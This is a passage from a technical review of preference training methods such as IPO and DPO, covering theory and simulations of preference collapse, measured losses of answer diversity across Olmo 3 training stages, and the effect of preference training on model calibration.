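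The next table gives Ash's final share at τ = 1, calculated from these formulas with a uniform original reference.

| | Fixed reference (α = 0) | Mostly following (α = 0.9) | Always the latest model (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling from a fixed source (λ = 0) | 41.3% | 86.4% | 100% |
| All answers from the current model (λ = 1) | 41.6% | 91.6% | 100% |

In this example, the choice of reference matters far more than the source of the answers. The 100% figure is a limit that Ash approaches over repeated rounds. With the fixed source, Ash reaches 86.4% after 10 rounds and 97.7% after 20.

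For α = 1, Chen and colleagues prove that the probability of the top-ranked answer goes to 1 and entropy to zero, and that from some round onwards entropy falls every time. The proof requires strongly transitive preferences, some data from the fixed source, and a top answer that does strictly better than the second against at least one opponent. For α below 1, entropy stays above zero, but the top answer's share eventually reaches at least

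1 − 1 / (exp(λδ / (2τ(1−α))) − 1)

Here δ is (1−λ) times the smallest difference in win rate against the fixed source between neighbouring answers in the ranking. The bound approaches 1 as τ falls or α approaches 1. As stated, it also requires that the original reference not favour lower-ranked answers, a condition the paper states explicitly in its version for DPO.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a larger on-policy share λ adds to the collapse, but this bound only weakly supports that conclusion. Because δ contains the factor 1−λ, the bound depends on λ(1−λ), which is largest when half the data are on-policy and zero when none or all of them are. At λ = 0 the bound guarantees nothing, although the first row of the table shows strong concentration there. They also say that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent long-run concentration, because later rounds dilute its influence.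 For α below 1, however, the settled policy still contains π_ref(y) in full. The reference may matter little in practice, but only because the win-rate term has grown so large.

The same results hold for DPO, and the cause of the collapse is clearest when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Sampling then doesn't affect the optimum, so training on the model's own answers with a fixed reference gives the same policy in every round. At τ = 1 with an even reference, a 60:40 preference gives a 60:40 policy after any number of rounds. With α = 0.9, the policy ends at 98.3:1.7, regardless of where the answers came from.

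### Preferences that form a cycle

Preferences can also run in a circle, for instance when raters weigh accuracy in one comparison and brevity in another. Chen and colleagues analyse three answers, each of which beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, with a uniform original reference and a uniform fixed source. Giving each answer a third of the probability is then a fixed point, but IPO moves away from it and oscillates if

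α² + a²λ² / (3τ²) > 1

For 75:25 preferences, a is 0.25. With a fixed reference and only on-policy data, the oscillation starts when τ is below 0.14. With α = 0.9, it starts when τ is below 0.33. For DPO, both thresholds are four times higher. At α = 1, both methods oscillate at every τ if any of the data are on-policy.

Suppose a policy starts by giving three answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, with τ = 0.1 and a fixed reference. After one round, the third answer leads with 42%. After three rounds, the second leads with 48%, and after four, the first leads with 59%. The model's answers may look varied when averaged over many rounds, but people who use any one version would see one answer strongly favoured.

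IPO provably settles on a single policy, whatever the preferences and the starting point, if

α + (λ / 2τ) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

P is the table of preference probabilities, and the double bars denote the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For four answers the norm is at most 1.5, so with a fixed reference and τ = 0.1, the condition guarantees convergence if at most 13% of the data are on-policy. Many processes that violate the condition also converge. The worst-case form of the guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows, so it is of little use for real text unless most pairs of answers are evenly matched.

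Convergence doesn't imply variety either. With no on-policy data, the condition for convergence holds for every α below 1, but at α = 0.9 and τ = 1 the process converges to 86.4% probability on Ash.

### Simulations with human scores

Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on preferences derived from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 model answers with human scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers for each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of answers, they picked one of the five attributes at random and used the logistic function to turn the difference in scores into a preference probability. They kept the 4,924 preference tables that were strongly transitive and the 118 that had cycles, and discarded the rest.

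Each simulation ran for 3,000 rounds from a uniform start. Among the strongly transitive tables, raising α or lowering τ brought the final entropy close to zero. In one example with α = 0.95, all the probability ended on the best answer. Among the cyclic tables, the same changes produced larger oscillations on average, though their size varied widely between tables. One table oscillated both at α = 0.9 with τ = 1.25 and at α = 0.45 with τ = 0.0625. The broad patterns held when the simulation estimated each preference from only five noisy comparisons.

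When they varied λ separately, a larger on-policy share slightly raised the final entropy on average for both IPO and DPO. This contradicts the paper's main text, which lists on-policy sampling among the causes of collapse. The rise may come from the effect seen with Dustbin, where data full of good answers separate the lower-ranked ones less sharply.

These simulations update four probabilities per prompt with an exact formula and don't train a language model. The human scores are real, but nobody expressed the preferences in the tables, and the cycles come from mixing attributes at random, so the share of cyclic tables doesn't estimate how often people's preferences are circular. The results confirm that the theory's predictions hold for its own equations well beyond the cases in the proofs. Simulations of this kind can't show whether a network with shared parameters would concentrate at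 the same rate.

### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, study a version of IPO that draws fresh answers from the current policy throughout training. A separate preference model labels them. The reference stays fixed, which corresponds to α = 0 and λ = 1, and the optimum must satisfy

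π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y preferred to π)/τ)

where p(y preferred to π) is the win rate of y against the policy's own answers. This condition describes the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to give the preferred answer and each pays a KL penalty for leaving the reference. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected update of online IPO is the same as that of self-play, in which a policy learns by competing against a copy of itself.

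An equilibrium can be varied or concentrated, depending on the preferences. In the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a probability of one third, because favouring any one answer would let another beat it. Among Ash, Smoke and Dustbin, no answer beats Ash, so the equilibrium favours Ash, with a probability of 41.6% at τ = 1 and 91.6% at τ = 0.1. Training may fail to reach a varied equilibrium. Chen and colleagues move all the way to a new optimum before collecting new answers, and in a cycle these large steps can overshoot. Online IPO collects new answers after each small step, so the instability result doesn't directly apply to it.

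IPO-MD samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference. This idea comes from Nash-MD, an earlier method for finding the same kind of equilibrium, which has the current policy compete against such a mixture. Nash-MD forms a geometric mixture by multiplying powers of the two probabilities and rescaling. The model of repeated rounds by Chen and colleagues instead samples from a weighted average, which preserves rare answers better. If the current policy gives an answer 0.01% of the time and the reference gives it 25% of the time, an equal average gives it about 12.5%, while the geometric mixture gives it 0.5% before rescaling. For safety training, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) approximates the mixture with a moving average of the model and reports that off-policy samples made training more stable.

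### The case for on-policy data

The main argument for on-policy sampling is that a fixed dataset cannot correct a model's errors on answers outside it. Calandriello and colleagues point out that a policy can reach a low loss on recorded pairs while choosing bad answers that the data do not contain. Likelihood displacement is one way this can happen. If training a model to prefer No over Never makes it answer Yes, a dataset containing only No and Never cannot reveal the error. Fresh samples would contain many Yes answers, and training on their labels could then lower the probability of Yes.

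Chen and colleagues cite several groups who found that training on newly sampled answers outperforms purely offline training, and others who improved results by sampling a wider range of answers. A model can perform better while its answers become less varied, so these findings don't refute the theory of collapse. But the simulations couldn't have shown the benefit of a wider range, because they never add new answers to the original four.

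The formulas suggest that developers can get much of this benefit without the collapse by sampling fresh answers and leaving the reference fixed. Some still refresh the reference during training to stabilise the updates, as in Trust-Region DPO, which Chen and colleagues cite. An experiment that changes both the data and the reference between rounds can't show which of them reduced variety. Separating their effects would require at least one run with fresh answers and a fixed reference, and another with fixed answers and a refreshed reference.

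On-policy data also become less informative as the policy concentrates on fewer answers. If a model gives answer A 98.3% of the time and B 1.7%, only 3.3% of randomly drawn pairs contain both, and nearly all the rest compare A with itself. If A's lead came from a few accidental labels, raters would rarely see the pairs they need to correct it. Drawing some answers from a more varied source keeps comparisons between A and B in the data.

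## How much diversity language models lose, and whether the loss matters

The theories so far explain how training could narrow a model's answers, but not how much variety real models lose. In the most detailed study, fully trained models kept little more than a third of the base model's semantic diversity. Researchers disagree about whether preference training causes this loss or whether supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes first, has already caused most of it. They also disagree about whether the loss is harmful, because a model's answers also become less varied when it stops making mistakes.

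An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), examined PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, rather than DPO or IPO. It found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and between answers to different prompts. Researchers have since tried to identify which stage of training is responsible.

### Which stage removes the variety

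The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, published a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, from school mathematics to short stories. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6.

The checkpoints belong to three lines that share one base model. Think models reason at length before they answer. Their training began with supervised learning on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO on about 200,000 pairs and then reinforcement learning. Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their supervised examples came from a wider range of sources and their DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs. The six RL-Zero models were trained from the base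 model with reinforcement learning alone. For the Think models, Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
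| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised training caused the largest loss of diversity in both model lines that used it. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their diversity but improved much less, solving 50% to 61% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

DPO removed less diversity from Think than from Instruct, partly because Think had less diversity left. But it also removed a smaller share of what was left, about a tenth compared with more than a third for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in an already narrow model the chosen and rejected answers have similar implicit rewards, which makes DPO's gradient small. But the DPO loss pushes harder on a pair when the gap between these rewards is smaller. The gradient could still be small if the two answers were so alike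 that raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other nearly cancelled out, but the study didn't measure this.

DPO's effect also varied between tasks. In the Instruct line it removed 63 points on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will do, and 53 points on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. It removed only 9 points on stories and 2 on WildBench, a collection of real user requests.

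On a few tasks DPO increased diversity. In the Think line it added 1 point on MBPP (short programs), 3 on geometry and 5 on algebra. In the Instruct line it added 21 points on GSM8K. New mistakes don't explain that gain, since accuracy rose from 73% to 77% and semantic diversity among correct answers rose from 0.098 to 0.137, slightly above the base model's 0.135. Reinforcement learning then lowered diversity by 37 points. An increase at the DPO stage is consistent with the formula for DPO's optimum, under which probability can spread out if the reference model concentrates on answers that people like less.

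### Why the two lines are hard to compare

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the training data affects where the loss occurs. Comparing Think with Instruct can't isolate the effect of the data, because Olmo's developers changed the supervised examples, the preference pairs and the answer format together. Nobody trained a model on the supervised data from one and the preference pairs from the other.

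A bigger difficulty is that Instruct's supervised training started from Think's supervised checkpoint, not from the base model. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's diversity, and further training on broader data raised this to 62%, leaving Instruct with a net loss of 38 points. This suggests that varied data can restore some diversity to a narrow model, but it doesn't show how much the base model would have lost if its first supervised training had used the broader data.

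The paper also says that Think lost more diversity than Instruct at the supervised stage on all 15 tasks, but its own figures show Instruct losing more on WildBench and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. Both lines ended with similar diversity. The paper interprets this as a floor that data can delay reaching but cannot raise. This is weak evidence for a general floor, because it comes from only two lines, one of which branches off from the other.

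The sampling settings are less of a problem. Olmo's developers recommend a temperature of 1.0 for the base model, but Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every model to keep the comparison even. At the recommended settings, the base model's semantic diversity was 0.368 instead of 0.323. Compared with that higher figure, the final Think model keeps about a third of the base model's diversity rather than 38%, so the lower temperature slightly understates the loss. The check covered only the base model, so it doesn't show how much variety a user could recover by raising the temperature of a post-trained model.

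### Results from other models

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute most of the loss of diversity to DPO. They had models write 50 stories for each of 53 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. Each story continued a different short opening by a human writer, because base models otherwise often fail to produce a story. In all five model families, the instruction-tuned version wrote less varied stories than the base model.

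Peeperkorn and colleagues also measured each training stage of OLMo and OLMo 2, two predecessors of Olmo 3. The steep drop at DPO appeared in two measures that pool the stories from all prompts and compare them with human stories. Recall is the share of human stories that fall within the region of embedding space that the generated stories cover. MAUVE compares the two collections as a whole, so either lower quality or lower diversity can reduce it. The scores computed separately for each prompt declined at both the supervised and DPO stages, and a later stage of reinforcement learning had little effect.

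This finding and the Olmo 3 results for stories can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In Olmo 3, supervised training removed 56 points in the Think line and 49 in the Instruct line, while DPO removed only 6 and 9. Those figures compare answers to the same prompt. If DPO gave every story the same tone whatever the prompt, the pooled measures would fall sharply, but the differences between stories on one prompt might barely change. Which stage looks worse therefore depends partly on whether one cares about variety within a prompt or across prompts. The models' training data also differed.

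Neither study compared DPO with other preference objectives. The same Sheffield group had done so a few months before its Olmo 3 study. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, for example on news articles after training on Reddit posts. They compared supervised fine-tuning with five preference methods:

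- DPO
- KTO, which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad
- ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training and needs no reference model
- PPO
- GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others in the same group

IPO was not among them, so none of these comparisons tests whether its bound would have reduced the loss.

The group measured diversity only for summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, with 16 samples per prompt at temperature 1.0. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after supervised training on the Reddit data. Adding DPO roughly halved it, to 0.24, while with ORPO it was 0.32.

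The training data also affected diversity. In another condition, a larger "teacher" model wrote new summaries of the news articles, and the training data marked these as preferred to the original ones. Semantic diversity then fell to 0.07 or 0.08 under the methods that learn from a fixed dataset, but remained at 0.22 under PPO and 0.25 under GRPO, which train on the model's own samples. GRPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 80% of comparisons and DPO's in 79%, so by this measure the additional variety did not lower quality.

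The trained models repeated the teacher's stock phrases. For example, their summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all opened with "The article discusses". Karouzos and colleagues found the teacher's stock phrases in about 10% of these models' summaries, compared with 0.2% of summaries by models trained on the original data. The supervised data for the Think models also came from very few teachers, which may help explain why those models lost so much diversity at the supervised stage.

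### More varied words, less varied meanings

Counting different words would have missed most of the diversity loss in Olmo 3. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the corrected n-gram score rose from 0.42 in the base model to 0.58 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.32 to 0.12. The two measures diverged most for stories, where the word-level score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 and semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers on average, and 16 from either final model to about 1.8.

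Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models express nearly the same content in varied language. The word-level score may have risen partly because it started unusually low. Peeperkorn and colleagues note that base models often produce repetitive text when asked for a story, and repetition lowers an n-gram score. On GSM8K, however, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

To test whether reasoning before answering is what makes the final answers so similar, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, which forced them to answer at once. They report that this lowered accuracy without restoring diversity on any task. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summaries, where semantic diversity doubled on Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, and rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The quality of the summaries also fell sharply.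 On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share that an AI judge preferred to the reference summary dropped from 98% to 50%. The added diversity therefore came largely from worse summaries, which few users would want.

### Removed errors and narrowing among correct answers

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared how much semantic diversity fell among all answers with how much it fell among the correct ones.

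On IFEval, overall diversity fell from 0.349 in the base model to 0.154 in the final Instruct model. Diversity among correct answers fell by almost the same amount, from 0.333 to 0.155. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, overall diversity fell from 0.411 to 0.093, but diversity among correct programs fell only from 0.123 to 0.091. Dividing the fall among correct answers by the overall fall gives the share of the loss that is real narrowing. The next table compares the shares stated in the paper with shares calculated from its published scores for the two final models.

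| Task | Narrowing, as stated | Narrowing, calculated from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 91–95% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP | 38% | 62–65% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | about 10% (Instruct) |

The paper doesn't explain the differences. The order of the tasks is nearly the same either way, but for MBPP the conclusion changes from mostly removed errors to mostly narrowing. Another of the paper's measures, the distance between the syntax trees of correct programs, supports the higher figure. Syntax trees show how a program is built regardless of its variable names. On MBPP the average distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think and 0.69 in Instruct.

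The HumanEval result rests on very little data. With 16 attempts at each problem, the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems, or about 23, and the calculation uses even fewer because it needs at least two correct answers to a problem. These are presumably the easiest problems, where correct programs tend to look alike, whereas the figures for the trained models cover nearly the whole set. The comparison could therefore hide a real loss of diversity. The training data also contain up to 30% of HumanEval's text.

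Karouzos and colleagues present the split as a way to settle an older dispute. They cite *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* by Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) for the view that the apparent loss of diversity is just quality control, and reply that this holds for only some tasks.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, find that preference training can increase "effective semantic diversity", which is diversity among answers that meet a quality threshold. Preference-tuned models were often less diverse on measures that ignore quality, especially if they were trained with reinforcement learning. But the same models had more effective semantic diversity than base models and models with only supervised training.

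This result can hold even if usable answers have become more alike. Suppose someone draws 16 answers from a base model and finds four usable ones, all different. The same number of draws from a preference-tuned model gives 14 usable answers that contain six different ideas. Any two usable answers from the tuned model are more likely to match, but the user still gets six ideas instead of four. This advantage depends on the threshold for calling an answer usable. If nearly all of the base model's answers met it, filtering would remove few of them, and the base model would give more distinct usable ideas.

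Shypula and colleagues draw their conclusion about preference-tuned models as a group, not about IPO specifically. But their work does show that when many of a base model's answers are unusable, a fall in average diversity after tuning is a poor reason to prefer the base model.

### Where the loss matters

In mathematics, the loss does little harm to someone who wants one correct answer. The final Think model got 93% of its GSM8K attempts right, compared with 52% for the base model. Most of the lost variety was among correct solutions, but even the base model's correct solutions to a GSM8K problem were equivalent to only 1.7 different ones, compared with 1.3 for Think. The loss matters more when a system draws many samples and relies on differences between them, as in majority voting.

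If any program that passes the tests will do, a model loses little by writing the same one each time. Alternatives become useful when the first approach fails for a reason the tests didn't cover. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, make the same point about agents that act in several steps. For example, a shopping agent that has learned only one route to a product is stuck when that route is blocked.

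Summaries of a single article should largely agree, because they report the same facts. In the domain-shift study by Karouzos and colleagues, training on the teacher's summaries gave a contradiction-based diversity score of 0.88, compared with 1.05 to 1.10 for models whose supervised data included the original news summaries. They regard this lower diversity as desirable. In the Olmo 3 Instruct line, DPO caused large losses of diversity, but it also raised the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference, from 20% to 95% on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 52% to 94% on XSum, another news dataset. On Reddit posts, DPO removed 19 points of diversity and that share fell from 72% to 70%. Sameness across articles is harder to defend than agreement about one article, because readers don't need every summary on a news site to open with the same words.

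In fiction, quality and variety conflict. Sixteen stories from the Olmo 3 base model were equivalent to 6.9 different ones, compared with 2.6 for sixteen from either final model. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. The judge compares single stories, so it can't penalise a model for writing much the same story every time. The trained model is better for someone who wants one good story, but it may not be for someone who wants ten plot ideas, and a thousand people who enter the same prompt will get similar stories. Supervised training accounts for most of both changes. The Instruct model already won 93% of comparisons before DPO.

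The loss of diversity is most concerning on questions where people's values differ, because there is no set of correct answers to justify it. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, both final Olmo 3 models lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, and 16 answers were equivalent to only 1.6 distinct ones. The contradiction score fell less, from 1.09 to 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct, so Think's answers still contradict one another more often than they agree. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether these contradictions reflect different positions or inconsistency.

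They also acknowledge that their measures show that answers have become more alike, but not which perspectives have disappeared. A model that sets out both sides of a dispute in every answer could get the same low diversity score as one that always argues for the same side, even though readers would learn about the disagreement only from the first. To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to label the positions in each answer and compare those positions with the range of views people hold.

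## What preference training does to calibration

When training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, the model becomes more confident in those answers, and its calibration worsens unless its accuracy rises to match. The DPO loss falls as the margin h between the chosen and rejected answers widens, whether or not the resulting probability matches how often the model is right.

### How a larger margin changes ECE

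Asked a multiple-choice question about the capital of Australia, a model gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 20%, and Melbourne and Perth 10% each. Across all questions where it gives its top answer 60%, that answer is right 60% of the time, so the model is calibrated.

Suppose preference training on other prompts raises the margin of the top answer over each alternative by h. This multiplies the odds of the top answer by e^h, but accuracy doesn't change because the same answer stays on top. The table compares this model with a second one that is also right 60% of the time but starts with only 40% probability on its top answers.

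| Added margin h | Confidence, first model | ECE | Confidence, second model | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 64% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.32 | 83% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 97% | 0.37 | 93% | 0.33 |

The first model's calibration gets worse from the start. The second model is underconfident, so its calibration improves until h reaches 0.81, where its confidence is 60%, and then it becomes overconfident. The loss doesn't make training stop at that point. None of the studies below measured this improvement in a model that began underconfident, so the second case is only a calculation.

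### Measurements on aligned models

The calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) were an early sign of the problem, showing worse calibration after RLHF. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the same problem in four open models. Three had been trained with DPO: a Llama 3.1 model from the Tulu project, OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B. The paper describes the fourth, Vicuna-7B, as aligned by RLHF, but the paper's appendix mentions only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user conversations.

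The test questions came from MMLU (exams in 57 subjects), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). Each model had to answer with a single letter, and its confidence was that letter's share of the total probability assigned to A, B, C and D. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.142 for Vicuna to 0.201 for Mistral, and the plots show that the models were overconfident.

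These figures are for the models after alignment. The paper shows how ECE changed during training only in a plot of successive stages of the Llama model, without giving the earlier values as numbers. Its download link for that model leads to the final Tulu release rather than the DPO checkpoint, so the measurement may include the effect of a later training stage.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, which Xiao had analysed in the earlier work on RLHF. On their account, a model that learns to favour chosen answers too strongly would also put too much probability on one answer letter in a multiple-choice question. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether models with more preference collapse also had higher ECE.

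*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.017 to 0.097 for the base models and from 0.262 to 0.400 for the tuned ones. The tuned models were also less accurate, by 8 to 11 points.

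This comparison covers supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, and the base and tuned models received different prompts. To separate the effect of the prompt, Huang and colleagues also tested three tuned models with the base models' plain prompts. The next table counts wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, chat prompt | Tuned, plain prompt |
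|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the model's weights cause most of the increase in confident errors. But removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama, so their counts support this conclusion only narrowly for Mistral and not for the other two. Without the chat format, the tuned models still made at least four times as many confident errors as the base models. Training therefore did have an effect, but a comparison that ignores the prompt format would greatly exaggerate it.

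### Restoring calibration without losing accuracy

Xiao and colleagues also ask when a model's calibration can be repaired without lowering its accuracy. They define a critical accuracy, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below this threshold, in what they call the calibratable regime, can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, but a model above it will always have some calibration error.

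They bound the expected calibration error (ECE) by twice the distance between the model's accuracy and the critical accuracy. If the critical accuracy is 60%, a model with 50% accuracy should have an ECE between 0 and 0.20. A badly trained model can exceed this limit, but they expect further fine-tuning to bring its ECE back below it easily.

The second regime follows from the definition, since a model that exceeded the critical accuracy with zero ECE would raise the critical accuracy. The theory also depends on some limit to what the network can learn, because a policy that could represent any distribution could give every correct answer 100% probability, making the critical accuracy 100% too. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding the critical accuracy for a real architecture is an open problem, so engineers can't use the theory to predict which regime a model will be in.

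Their first method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the aligned model on 3,000 exam questions with the ordinary supervised loss on the letter of the correct answer. Regularised CFT also trains on the text of the questions, which raises accuracy further, and adds a penalty on calibration error. It sorts the questions into bins by confidence and measures accuracy in each bin, and the penalty pulls the model's confidence towards that accuracy.

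The table gives ECE on 2,000 held-out questions from the same three datasets. It includes temperature scaling, which uses a single number to adjust confidence after training.

| Model | Aligned model | Temperature scaling | CFT | Regularised CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 |
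| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 |

CFT lowered ECE in every model and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, which supports the claim that aligned models are in the calibratable regime. But temperature scaling beat CFT on all four models when measured by class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all four answer letters rather than only the top one.

Regularised CFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points on these datasets but by only 2 to 8 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in training. The calibration penalty did little to improve calibration in three of the models. Adding it lowered Llama's accuracy from 89.6% to 83.4% and left its ECE almost unchanged, at 0.090 compared with 0.088. The results for OLMo and Mistral were similar. Only Vicuna's ECE improved clearly, from 0.122 to 0.047, and its accuracy dropped by 23 points.

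*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares several authors, did not reproduce CFT's low error. After CFT, each of the same four models had an ECE of about 0.24, even though the training and test questions again came from the same datasets. The two studies used different mixtures of questions and different training settings, and CFT's success seems to depend on details that neither paper isolates.

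### Supervised training, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make the most direct comparison of training methods in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways, each for 1,600 steps on data from the same seven tasks. For the four tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. The other three were school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia questions (TriviaQA) with and without supporting documents. On these, the model answered and was then asked whether its answer was correct. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

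Besides ECE, they report AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for detecting errors, and 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
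| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised training did far better than the other methods on both measures of confidence, but DPO also lowered ECE. The experiment couldn't show whether DPO damages a calibrated model, because the starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning and gave most of its answers a confidence close to 100%.

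Xie and colleagues say DPO's ECE fell because accuracy rose. That explanation fits the four tasks with fixed answers. On HellaSwag, for example, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, accuracy rose by 9.7 points and ECE fell by 0.082. But the explanation doesn't fit TriviaQA without documents, where ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.172 although accuracy dropped by about a point.

Grouping the TriviaQA answers by confidence shows why ECE fell. The original model gave 98% confidence to a group that was right only 34% of the time. After DPO, confidence was near zero for every group that was right less than 30% of the time and near 100% for every group that was right more than 60% of the time. The model now switched from "No" to "Yes" at a better point, but it still expressed almost no intermediate confidence. About half of its remaining ECE on this task came from underconfidence, so "sharpened"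 describes the DPO model better than "overconfident".

Nearly all of the fall in average AUROC comes from GSM8K, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks barely changed. AUROC rose on HellaSwag and TriviaQA and fell on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

The DPO data were also unusual. For the fixed-answer tasks, the rejected answer was a random wrong label. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, it was an empty string, so those pairs taught the model to give an answer, and only the added "Is this answer correct?" examples taught it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary preference data, in which people compare two complete answers, could affect calibration differently.

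### Does DPO have to produce overconfidence?

Xie and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that DPO pushes the model towards overconfidence because it fits only relative preferences. Supervised training instead minimises the KL divergence from the data to the model, so with representative data it teaches the model to give each answer a probability that matches how often it occurs.

Their own fixed-answer data provide a way to check this. Suppose the model can't distinguish between certain questions, and let P(y) be the share of these questions on which option y is correct. Each pair consists of the correct option and a randomly chosen wrong one. Among pairs that contain both A and B, A is the chosen answer in a share P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)). This is a Bradley-Terry model with the score log P(y), so the formula for DPO's optimum gives

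π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · P(y)^(1/τ)

If the reference is uniform and τ = 1, the optimum is P itself and the model is perfectly calibrated. Fitting relative preferences therefore doesn't by itself cause overconfidence. But if the reference is already calibrated, π_ref equals P, and the optimum becomes

π_opt(y) ∝ P(y)^(1 + 1/τ)

The exponent is greater than 1 at every finite τ, so DPO makes a calibrated reference overconfident. Even at τ = 1, DPO counts the same evidence twice, once in the reference and once in the preference data, so a 55:45 split becomes 60:40. At τ = 0.05, the value used in the experiment, the exponent is 21 and the same split becomes 98.5:1.5.

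The paper's conclusion that DPO tends to produce overconfidence is therefore right in this ideal case, but for a different reason from the one given there. The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the model treats indistinguishable questions alike rather than memorising each one.

### Weak preferences and softened labels

Some pipelines give a slight preference the same label as a strong one, even when they have an estimate of its strength. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) train a small model to predict human preferences and use it to label pairs of answers for a larger model. The answer with the higher score becomes the chosen one, whether the small model gives it a 55% or a 99% chance of being preferred.

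They then weight each pair's loss by the small model's confidence, from 0 for a 50% prediction to 1 for certainty. A 55% prediction gets a weight of 0.1. With human labels for only 20% of the data, DPO using this method scored higher on a separate reward model than ordinary DPO with labels for all of it. They report answer quality but not calibration.

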